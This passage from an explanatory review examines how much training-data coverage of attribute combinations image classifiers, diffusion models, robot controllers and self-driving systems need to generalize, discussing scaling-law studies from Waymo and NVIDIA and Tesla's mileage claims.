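The red triangle is the red circle minus the blue circle plus the blue triangle, or 31 − 34 + 54 = 51. Circle and blue cancel, which leaves red plus triangle, or 1 + 50 = 51. The red star is the red square minus the yellow square plus the yellow star, or 21 − 29 + 79 = 71. The same method gives each of the other six empty cells from three filled ones.

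The published proof contains a small error. It treats the eight sums as eight independent equations for the eight unknown parts, but only seven are independent. Adding 1 to every colour part and subtracting 1 from every shape part would leave the whole table unchanged, including the missing cells. The conclusion still holds, because the proof also requires the vectors for each attribute to sum to zero, which rules out such a shift.

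The arrangement of the filled cells matters as much as their number. Suppose the eight filled cells were instead red and blue with square and circle, and green and yellow with triangle and star. Every value would still appear in two combinations, but no chain of filled cells would connect red to triangle, so the filled cells would not determine the red triangle. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for a related additive model. An unseen combination must lie in the "affine hull" of the seen ones, meaning it can be built by adding and subtracting seen combinations with weights that sum to one (+1, −1 and +1 in the original arrangement). A dataset designer can check this from the list of combinations before training.

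The theorem also requires each training combination to have the same number of images, with everything unlabelled varying evenly within it. Real features are long vectors, and the vectors for the parts must span enough independent directions for a classifier to read one attribute without interference from the other. A 4 × 4 grid requires seven such directions. Uselis and colleagues note that this last condition can fail when an attribute has many values.

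The most restrictive condition is that the features must already be additive. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing about three quarters of the grid. Two combinations per value are therefore enough for a model whose features are already additive, but they don't seem to be enough to make the features additive.

### Models pretrained on large collections

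A model might acquire the structure from earlier training on other images. Uselis and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They left the models' features unchanged and used the theorem's method, with two combinations per value, to find a vector for each part. On every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. No model achieved the perfect score that exact additivity would allow.

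The team also trained small classifiers on the unchanged features, using different shares of the FSprites grid. The table gives accuracy on the combinations left out:

| Pretrained model | 25% of grid | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, large transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

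All of the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed wide coverage to become reliable. Nobody checked which combinations of colour, shape or animal were in the pretraining data, so some of the "unseen" combinations may have appeared there.

Large datasets collected from the web have gaps too. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with captions, and found that most cells of the grid were empty. Pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never appear. The count somewhat overstates the harmful gaps, because some pairs, such as "liquid bed", describe things that hardly exist, and a photograph can show a tiny seat without a caption that says so.

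### Generating images instead of classifying them

A classifier only has to choose between known labels, while a diffusion model has to generate an image, which it does by gradually removing noise. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked diffusion models to draw objects with requested properties. A program then measured whether each drawing had the right shape, colour, size, position, rotation or number of objects.

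Four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations. The team fixed the total number of training images at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many combinations those images covered. Accuracy on the combinations missing from training rose as the images covered more of the grid, even though each combination in the training set then had fewer images. Tripling the number of images while covering the same share of the grid did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images spread over 75% of the grid, the models drew every missing combination correctly.

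This experiment separates the effect of coverage from that of data volume more cleanly than the k = 1 test did. With about 15,000 images and grids of several sizes, accuracy on missing combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. In a grid with sixteen colours, six colours per shape fill 37.5% of the cells. Together with the improvement that Uselis and colleagues saw in larger grids, this suggests that how many different values each value is paired with may matter more than the percentage of cells filled. If so, the share of combinations needed in training falls as attributes gain more values.

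Sethi and colleagues also tried other pairs of properties. Each entry below is the accuracy of one property on combinations absent from training:

| Pair | Property measured | 25% of grid | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
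| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Every combination in this table had the same number of images, so training on a larger share of the combinations also meant training on more images. Only the experiment with colour and shape held the total fixed. Most pairs follow the same pattern, but shape and count do not. In most drawings from the shape and count models, objects touched each other, and the measuring program treats touching objects as one. Drawing three stars side by side requires spacing that depends on both the shape and the number, which might explain why learning each separately was not enough.

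Wide coverage of combinations did not help much with values outside the training range. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. An unfamiliar value for one property could also cause errors in another. When Sethi and colleagues requested a position outside the training range, accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were all familiar. An engineer who finds a car misjudging the size of obstacles might therefore collect data on more sizes when the missing data was about position.

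### Why some pairs are harder than others

In the largest of these studies, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets and varied how closely the test images resembled the training images. In the easier tests, every pair of values in a test image had occurred together in training, and only combinations of three or more values were new. In the hardest compositional test, some pairs were new as well.

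On dSprites and 3DShapes, most models scored close to 100% in the easier tests and did much worse when pairs were missing from training. This is some support for using pairwise coverage as a target for training data, but only for simple images. On other datasets, the difference between the tests was smaller because some models struggled even when they had seen all the pairs.

Camposampiero and colleagues also tested each pair of attributes separately and found that most models consistently had difficulty with certain pairs, such as shape and size. Sethi and colleagues found that this pair was also hard for image generation. One likely reason is that the two attributes affect the same pixels. Making a square smaller changes the outline that distinguishes it from a circle, whereas painting it red does not. Models trained on an equal share of every pair's grid would then be much less reliable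 on some pairs than on others.

The design of the network also matters. Camposampiero and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and a modified version on the same data. The modified version has a separate first layer for each attribute and shares the remaining layers, which makes it 6% to 16% larger. On I-RAVEN, a dataset based on visual puzzles, the ordinary network got every attribute right on 11.3% of test images, and the modified version did so on 66.2%. A network with entirely separate parts for each attribute reached 76.1% but needed several times as many parameters. On Cars3D, the three designs scored 33.9%, 43.9% and 46.7%, in the same order.

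These failures are coverage-limited in the sense used here, since nearly every model was perfect when its training data included all the combinations. But changing the network also removed many of the errors without new data, so even when adding the missing data would fix a failure, it may not be the only fix or the cheapest. Using separate layers requires knowing the attributes in advance and labelling them in every training image, which is easy for puzzles but hard for street scenes.

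### From recognizing parts to choosing an action

Most of these results come from images of a single object with two to six known attributes. Uselis and colleagues label only two attributes and expect more to be harder. In most of the datasets, one attribute doesn't hide another. A red digit, for example, is as legible as a blue one. Road conditions, however, can interfere with each other. Headlights make a pedestrian visible at night, but they also light up fog, so a camera that works in darkness and in fog separately may fail when they occur together.

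Even a system that recognizes every part of a situation can choose the wrong action. Suppose a parked van half-blocks a self-driving car's lane. The car can steer round the van without stopping if nothing is coming the other way, and it does not need to stop for an oncoming car if its own lane is clear. When the van and an oncoming car are both present, it must stop behind the van and wait. If 1 means stopping and 0 means continuing, the method from the 4 × 4 grid adds the values for the van alone and the oncoming car alone, then subtracts the value for neither. This gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the car would pull out into the oncoming traffic.

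In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove a version of this for kernel models, a family of learning methods simple enough to analyse exactly. If a model's representation treats the parts separately, its output for a pair seen in training is the sum of a value for each part and a value for the pair. For a pair absent from training, the model can only add the values for the two parts. When there are three parts, the values learned for familiar pairs carry over to new triples.

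The number of scenes needed therefore depends on how the conditions interact. With ten factors of five values each, the grid has 9,765,625 combinations. If the right output is a sum of separate effects, one from each factor, 41 well-chosen scenes determine it for the entire grid, with one scene for a baseline and four for each factor. If every pair of values can also have its own effect, the number rises to 761, and if every triple can too, it rises to 8,441. If all ten factors can interact in arbitrary ways, every combination is needed. These are minimums for measurements without noise, and a learned model would need many more examples.

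A neural network is not restricted to adding. Its later layers can combine the recognized parts by any rule, including "stop if there is a van and an oncoming car". But the rule has to come from somewhere, and the training data may not determine it. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that data about some combinations of objects never determines what happens in others without further assumptions. In their example, traffic signals control a car, and each signal says either "walk" to pedestrians or "drive" to the car. One possible rule is that the car brakes if any of its signals says "walk". Another is that it brakes if an odd number of them do. For a car with a single signal the rules are identical, so no amount of data from such cars can distinguish them. With two signals that both say "walk" and nobody crossing, the car brakes 80% of the time under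 the first rule and 20% under the second. (The example includes some random driver error.)

An engineer can make up for the missing data by assuming that only the presence of at least one "walk" signal matters. Data from cars with one signal is then enough to predict what cars with two will do. Ejaz and Bareinboim also tested networks without that assumption on simulated traffic. A network trained on 10,000 samples from a layout where no car had more than one signal gave poor estimates for a car with two. Adding data from a second layout corrected the estimates.

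## Robots taught a few of many possible task sequences

When a robot carries out several instructions in a row, each step changes the situation in which the next one starts. After it puts an object in a container, for example, the table looks different and its arm is somewhere else. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many combinations of steps such a robot must see before it can handle the others.

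### Sixty-four tasks made of three steps

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four coloured buttons. Each combination of object, container and button is a separate task, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. A motion-planning program produced 300 demonstrations of each, 19,200 in all. A simpler version without the button has 16 tasks and 8,000 demonstrations. A harder version, in which the robot puts two objects in two different containers, has 144 tasks and 14,400 demonstrations.

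The robot's controller is a neural network that learns to imitate the demonstrations. It receives images from two cameras, the position of the gripper and the instructions, and it outputs arm movements. Wang and colleagues trained it on some tasks and tested it on all of them. They usually gave each of three separately trained networks 30 attempts per task. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, so an unfamiliar word could not explain a failure on an unseen task.

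### Why knowing every instruction was not enough

The smallest training set had four tasks, which paired the first object with the first container and first button, the second object with the second container and second button, and so on. The network did well on those four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts at the others. As in the image experiments that gave each digit a single colour, a network could get every training example right by using only one of the instructions, such as the object's name.

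Success rose as the training set grew, but levelled off at about 8 of the 16 tasks in the simpler version and about 16 of the 64 in the version with buttons. Wang and colleagues also found that success on an unseen task rose with the number of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) that had occurred in training. With the four-task training set, no unseen task has more than one pair that occurred in training, and 24 of the 60 have none.

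Sixteen tasks are enough to include all 48 pairs. In this example, each cell gives the button that goes with an object and a container:

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | red | blue | green | yellow |
| Object 2 | blue | green | yellow | red |
| Object 3 | green | yellow | red | blue |
| Object 4 | yellow | red | blue | green |

Each colour appears once in every row and once in every column, so every pair occurs in exactly one task. The tasks form an orthogonal set, a covering array in which all pairs occur equally often. A network trained on an orthogonal set of 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the 48 unseen tasks.

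Training on all 64 tasks gave about the same success rate, so leaving out three quarters of them made almost no difference, provided that the remaining quarter contained every pair. Roughly one attempt in five failed even when the network had seen every task in training, so those failures were not due to missing combinations.

### How one step changes the next

Suppose the robot has practised pressing the red button only after putting the first object in the first container. In every example of that movement, the arm starts above the first container and the object lies inside it. A new task then requires the robot to put the object in the fourth container and press the red button. Once the object is in place, the arm is above the fourth container and the cameras show a scene that never preceded a press of the red button in training, so the network may produce the wrong movement. An orthogonal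 set reduces this problem because the robot practises every combination of container and button.

Wang and colleagues include this effect in a formula for the gap between a network's average error on the test tasks and on the training tasks:

gap ≤ M × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

M is the largest possible error on one example. D₁ measures how differently the values of one instruction, such as the object, are distributed in training and testing. D₂ does the same for the instructions that accompany it, and D₃ for the scenes and correct actions that follow from a complete set of instructions. Each D is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2.

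The formula is too loose to explain why covering pairs works. If the test gives all 64 tasks equal weight, D₂ is 1.875 for the four-task training set and 1.5 for the orthogonal set. Every error lies between 0 and M, so the gap can never exceed M, and an upper limit of 1.5 × M adds no information. Any 16 tasks that use each object, container and button four times also give 1.5, whether or not they include every pair. The formula is useful as a list of possible causes, but the evidence for covering pairs comes from the experiments.

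Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network trained on four tasks had failed to learn the movements themselves or only when to use them. They briefly trained it further on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Success on the tasks missing from the original set rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A network trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. They concluded that the first network had learned the movements but could not select the right ones for a new combination of instructions.

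That conclusion is plausible, since 64 demonstrations are very few for teaching a robot to grasp and place objects. However, the network saw each task once during the extra training, so the tasks were no longer unseen. The new demonstrations added both new scenes and new combinations of instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that limited coverage caused much of the original failure. Further training on the orthogonal set alone had a similar effect.

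### Steps that depend on each other

In the harder task, the robot must put two objects in different containers, but its instructions name a container only for the second object. The robot has to leave that container free when it places the first object, so the right first action depends on an instruction for a later step.

Wang and colleagues took 36 tasks of this kind and trained networks on 12 at a time. They varied how many of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container appeared in training. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put the first object in the container reserved for the second. When only four pairs appeared, it also became worse at grasping. Success on the trained tasks went up, probably because each remaining pair had more demonstrations.

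Some robot systems use a separate planner to avoid confusion between instructions, sending the controller only the instruction for the current step. That would help when steps are independent, although earlier steps could still leave an unfamiliar scene. Here it would cause a new failure, because an instruction only to put away the first object would not specify which container to avoid. The planner would have to include that restriction too.

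Ambiguous demonstrations are a separate problem that adding more combinations would not fix. When the instructions don't name a container, the demonstrations show several correct places for the same object, so the network has to learn from conflicting examples. In the simpler task, removing the container's name cut success from about 71% to 50%.

### Dividing a fixed number of demonstrations

Someone who can afford only a certain number of demonstrations has to choose between showing more tasks and showing each task more often. With 640 demonstrations, for example, the choice looks like this:

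| Demonstrations of | All 64 tasks | 16 orthogonal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task shown | 10 | 40 |
| Each pair of instructions | 40 | 40 |
| Each single instruction | 160 | 160 |

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using several different numbers of demonstrations. The orthogonal set did better with small and moderate numbers, and its advantage shrank with large ones. They attribute the advantage to concentrating the demonstrations on informative combinations. But both approaches show every pair equally often, so the orthogonal set doesn't give the robot more practice on any pair. A network with little data may learn a whole sequence more easily when it sees the same one many times, but the experiment doesn't test this.

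The comparison with randomly chosen tasks is easier to interpret. The researchers gave networks trained on a few tasks only 16 or 32 more demonstrations, and an orthogonal set of tasks brought much larger gains than random tasks did. Sixteen tasks drawn at random from the 64 miss about 15 of the 48 pairs on average, while an orthogonal set misses none. Needing fewer tasks also saves labor with physical robots, because a person has to rearrange the table for each new task.

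### Which kinds of variety help

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three training sets, each a tenth of a collection of over a million demonstrations. The first contained only a tenth of the scenes, the second only the tasks most relevant to the final test, and the third a random tenth of the demonstrations of every task. After the same additional training, real robots tried to wipe tables, fold shorts, pour water and make sandwiches. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores were 0.33 with the first set, 0.36 with the second and 0.46 with the third. The third set, the most varied, produced the best score although it had fewer demonstrations of the skills that the test required. When the surroundings or objects changed, a lack of varied scenes hurt performance more than a lack of varied skills.

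*HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarizes a similar result from Lin and colleagues (2025), who used over 40,000 human demonstrations. The number of different environments and objects mattered far more than the total number of demonstrations. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair of environment and object. With 32 environments, one object in each and 50 demonstrations per pair, a robot succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

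Each environment in that dataset had a single object, much like the four-task set that failed badly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differed because a robot pouring water should do much the same thing in any kitchen, so it loses little by not learning which objects belong where, while a robot choosing among containers must respond to each instruction separately.

All three studies support adding new situations over repeating old ones indefinitely. They differ on how widely to spread the data, but less than they seem to, because the narrow sets that Shi and colleagues tested left out whole scenes or skills, while the 16 orthogonal tasks already contained every pair. The other 48 tasks added only new arrangements of those pairs.

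More varied training tasks do not always help. In *MESA*, a set of simulated robot tests, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) added ten demonstrations of each of 736 extra tasks to a training set of 7,000 demonstrations. The best model's success rate on new combinations of familiar subtasks went from 46.7% to 45.6%, not a significant change. The extra tasks used familiar verbs with different objects and may not have taught the model what it lacked. The researchers also kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model had less practice on the original tasks.

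Choosing variety according to a model's weaknesses seems to work better. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on data that linked two properties, such as colour and object, and then gave them instructions that broke the link. When told to grasp a blue cup with only a blue star and a red cup on the table, the models more often matched the colour rather than the object. They tended to neglect verbs and sizes. Qi and colleagues therefore collected more demonstrations that varied the neglected properties. When all five properties varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way worked better than 800 chosen by simpler methods. In one case, involving verbs and sizes, a model did worse with this approach than with random selection (51% against 68%).

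A robot can fail when an object is in an unfamiliar place, even if its training data showed that object in several other places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small model to pick up five objects, showing each in only three of a table's five regions. The model grasped the correct object in 44% of attempts when it was in a familiar region and 0% when it was in an unfamiliar one. It still grasped some object in 31% of the attempts with unfamiliar regions, which fits the idea that robots learn movements more readily than they learn which instruction calls for them.

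Emukpere and colleagues then placed the objects at random anywhere on the table. With 100,000 demonstrations, the small model succeeded only 2% of the time, no better than with 10,000. A larger model reached 6%. Missing pairs of object and region can't explain these failures, because any object could appear in any region.

### Short sequences and low success rates

Wang and colleagues' sequences have two to four steps, and every object, container and button in the tests also appears in training. A longer sequence of five instructions with four possible values each has 1,024 full combinations, but sixteen tasks can include every pair of values. Nobody has shown that covering every pair would still be enough at that length, and a later step might depend on several earlier ones at once.

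Errors also accumulate as sequences get longer. If the three steps in the main experiment failed independently and equally often, each would succeed about 92% of the time, and a ten-step sequence at that rate would succeed only 44% of the time. A robot that fails one in five three-step attempts is already far too unreliable for work in which a mistake could injure someone.

A test with human demonstrations went much worse. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot on nine of 27 tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each, again chosen so that every pair occurred. It succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at the trained tasks and 13.0% at the unseen ones. They treat the similar rates as preliminary evidence of generalization, but the low success rate on trained tasks means the robot needs something other than more combinations.

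Larger models trained on many robots do better. *π0.7* (2026) reports success rates often above 90% on tasks seen in training and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. There was so much training data that the developers could not always tell which tasks were new, so some "unseen" tasks may have closely resembled training tasks.

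## Waymo's driving models and half a million hours of data

Researchers who teach robot arms can choose which tasks to demonstrate, but a company that records traffic mostly gets whatever happens on the road. The simplest way for it to get more rare combinations is to record more driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows.

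### What Waymo trained

The dataset has 59.8 million half-minute recordings of Waymo's safety drivers driving manually in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo puts the total at about 500,000 hours, although the paper's statistics list 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. The team cut each recording into overlapping windows that start 1.5 seconds apart, which produced 541 million training examples. Neighbouring windows show nearly the same scene, so the number of different situations is far smaller.

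The models receive data from Waymo's perception software rather than camera images. This data includes the position, speed and size of each road user over the past five seconds, the layout of the lanes, and the state of the traffic lights. From this, a model predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It builds each path from small steps chosen from a fixed list, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. If the perception software leaves out smoke or an officer's hand signals, these models can't learn about them, however many hours of data Waymo adds.

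Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven budgets of computation that spanned a range of more than a hundredfold. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the road users really did. The lowest loss at each budget followed a power law plus a constant:

loss = a × C^b + floor

Here C is the computation spent on training and b is negative. Without the floor, loss would fall by the same percentage each time computation doubled. The formula with a floor fitted the results much better, which means the percentage gains were already shrinking.

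A floor could mean that the models were close to the limit of what anyone can predict, since drivers do not always behave predictably. It could also come from the experiment, where the team mainly suspects the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples, and the basic perception features. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, and they have very different consequences for a company deciding whether to record more data.

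The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation used in training. With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times the parameters and trains on about 2.8 times the examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because driving logs consist mostly of uneventful driving, so a model needs many hours to learn the less common manoeuvres. They also suggest that driving may require less stored knowledge than language does.

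### From predicting traffic to driving in it

Loss is an open-loop measure because it compares a prediction with what a recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change the situations it faces next. A car that drifts 20 centimetres to the left has to plan its next move from there, and small errors can build up until the car leaves its lane.

For closed-loop tests, the team briefly trained the models further to follow a route, then let them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths, and the software chose one that was close to the others and made reasonable progress. Some of the surrounding traffic followed its recorded movements, and some reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

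Failures fell as training computation rose, again along a curve that levels off toward a minimum. This is better evidence than earlier comparisons between unrelated driving systems, because the models shared one design and differed mainly in scale. However, the measure counts excessive caution and a collision as equally bad, so the total doesn't show how much safer the larger models were. Model size and data also grew together along the curve, so it doesn't show the effect of the extra hours of data alone.

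Baniodeh and colleagues warn that the range of computation they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. Waymo is more confident in its public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, where it presents the result as a sign that real-world performance will improve with more data and computation. It also says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will help. The closed-loop tests used only simulated driving.

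The models also predicted better when they sampled more possible futures for each scene. Sampling let small models compete with larger ones up to a point, after which a larger model was more efficient.

### What other drivers' miles are worth

Each recording also shows how other people drive. To find out how useful this is, the team trained models to predict only the other road users, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observed driving reduced the loss about as much as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's staff.

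That makes other drivers an easy source of variety, since they presumably do things that professional safety drivers avoid. But all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the observed drivers were always near a Waymo vehicle. The comparison also used average loss, and the exchange rate between the two kinds of data could be quite different for rare manoeuvres.

### Lane keeping, turns and lane changes

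Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models that go directly from sensor input to a planned path, without separate programs for perception and planning. Most of the team worked or interned at NVIDIA. They trained the models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of camera recordings from more than ten countries, tested them in regions that did not appear in the training data, and separated the results by manoeuvre.

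The error below is the distance in metres between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds later. The last column shows how many hours of data a model with a larger image network needed to match the smaller model's result at 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error, 4,096 hours | Error, 8,192 hours | Hours for larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 | 0.880 | 2,970 |
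| Turn | 5.2% | 1.793 | 1.731 | 2,597 |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 | 1.543 | 1,815 |

Doubling the data at this scale reduced each error by only 2.5% to 3.5%. Over the whole range, from 16 to 8,192 hours, the fitted curves fall by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 30% for lane changes. Lane changes, the rarest manoeuvre, improved least. But turns were far less common than lane keeping and improved almost as much, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

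Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the smaller model's overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and that a 5% reduction would take 273,000. The second figure is so much larger because, according to their formula, even unlimited data of the same kind could only reduce the error to about 7% below its level at 8,192 hours.

The larger model's results suggest that much of the limit came from the model. It matched the smaller model's overall error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less, and the reduction was largest for lane changes. Someone who had tested only the smaller model might have concluded that the only way to improve lane changes was to record more of them. Adding cameras on the left and right also reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%, but barely affected lane keeping. More hours from a forward-facing camera would not show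 a car approaching from the side.

In closed-loop simulation, the benefit of more data ended much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested the models on two highway routes with little traffic and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and stayed at around one kilometre. Larger planning networks did not help, and neither did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's. (When *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites this study, it mentions steady closed-loop gains but not the plateau.)

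Staying in lane on a quiet highway is the most ordinary task in the dataset, so a shortage of rare traffic situations probably doesn't explain failures at it. Naumann and colleagues partly blame imitation learning, the method of training a model to copy recorded drivers. Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back. After a small error, the model can end up in a position absent from its training data and make a larger error.

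This failure may still come from a gap in coverage. The training data lacks examples of recoveries, which are rare in ordinary recordings no matter how many hours are collected. Naumann and colleagues suggest generating recovery paths and retraining on them, or training the model in closed loop so that it learns from its own mistakes.

### What an average error curve hides

An average is a poor guide to rare situations because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. The smaller NVIDIA model's average error at 8,192 hours was 0.912 metres. Suppose its error in a situation found in one scene in 10,000 rose from one metre to ten, which is easily enough to hit someone. The average would increase by only 0.9 millimetres, too little to notice on a graph.

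A falling curve therefore doesn't show whether the model is getting better at handling rare events. The model may be improving everywhere, or it may be getting slightly better at common driving while rare failures persist. Relating the amount of data to the unseen share of driving requires an assumption about how quickly situations become rare.

Suppose we rank all driving situations from most to least common, and the situation at rank r makes up a share c × r^-(1+a) of driving, where a is greater than zero and sets how quickly the shares fall, and c makes them add up to one. We also suppose that a model handles the situations in its training data and fails on all others.

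After N independent examples, the situation at rank r has appeared about N × c × r^-(1+a) times. This number falls to one at rank R = (cN)^(1/(1+a)). The model has seen most situations up to R and few beyond it. Adding up the shares beyond R gives approximately (c/a) × R^-a. Putting in the value of R shows that the unseen share is proportional to

N^(-a/(1+a))

Halving it takes 2^(1+1/a) times as much data. The result depends enormously on a:

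| a | Unseen share after a million examples | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8 times |
| 0.2 | 12% | 64 times |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2,048 times |

If a model needs k examples of each situation instead of one, it needs k times the data to reach the same unseen share. Halving that share still requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

The experiments with images and robot arms showed that models can handle some new combinations of familiar parts, so the assumption that a model fails on everything unseen is too pessimistic. Each new combination a model can handle reduces the number of situations that need recording. The derivation also assumes that examples arrive at their natural frequencies, so the formula does not apply when a developer chooses examples deliberately.

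Naumann and colleagues' fitted curve for overall error gives almost no information about how common the rarest situations are, so it is a poor basis for estimating a. The part of the error above the floor falls as N^-0.396, which would correspond to a value of about 0.66 for a. But that error comes mostly from lane keeping, and it can fall because the model gets more precise at things it has already seen.

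### Choosing what to add

Several studies suggest that selecting data works better than adding it at random. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. Baniodeh and colleagues describe the Zheng dataset as 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 types of scenario.

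Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, used scaling laws to choose training data. They divide the available data into groups, fit a separate curve for how each group improves the model, and repeatedly add data from the group with the largest predicted gain. In their own tests, this method used up to 80% less data than other selection methods and still beat them on a combined score for obeying driving rules. The score is again an average, so a group that matters only in very rare emergencies could still appear to add little.

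### Ten billion miles or a better way to learn

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given the best-known estimate of how much data full autonomy requires. In a post of 8 January 2026, quoted in Pplware's *Elon Musk afirma* (2026), he wrote that safe unsupervised driving requires "Roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* reports that he had earlier estimated that worldwide regulatory approval would require around 6 billion miles. It also quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, saying that the long tail is "sooo long, that most people can't grasp it".

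Ten billion miles is nearly 1,800 times the mileage in Waymo's study. Under the formula above, that increase would reduce the unseen share to about a fortieth if a is 1, but only to about half if a is 0.1, which corresponds to a longer tail. Musk gives the very long tail as the reason for collecting more miles, but the longer the tail, the less each additional mile helps. A mileage target makes sense only with some estimate of how the frequencies of situations fall and how well the model handles situations it has not seen.

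Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, writes, "I don't think there's a magical mileage milestone that unlocks autonomy," and adds that "not all data is equal". Experience so far gives this view some support. Teslarati reports that cars using Tesla's supervised driving software, Full Self-Driving, had passed 7 billion miles by early January 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026) reports that in December Tesla's robotaxis were still running on a limited scale in a handful of US cities, while Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen.

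Waymo says it has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. It maintains that a company learns things from driverless miles that it does not learn from supervised ones, because a human supervisor may unconsciously smooth over unusual situations. Waymo also uses laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's example shows that a company can run a driverless service without billions of miles on the road, but the comparison with Tesla can't establish which of these differences made that possible.

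*Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Rhein-Zeitung notes that he is known for ambitious predictions that Tesla later fails to meet.

Tesla has also changed the size of its model as well as the amount of data. The latest version of its driving software, v15, has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that v15 handles key safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version. Even if that figure is right, the larger model could account for much of the improvement.

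Those who think the learning method is the main limit often point out that people learn to drive with only tens of hours of practice. Waymo's 447,000 hours equal 51 years of nonstop driving. They argue that a method that needs decades of recordings must be missing something that more recordings will not supply.

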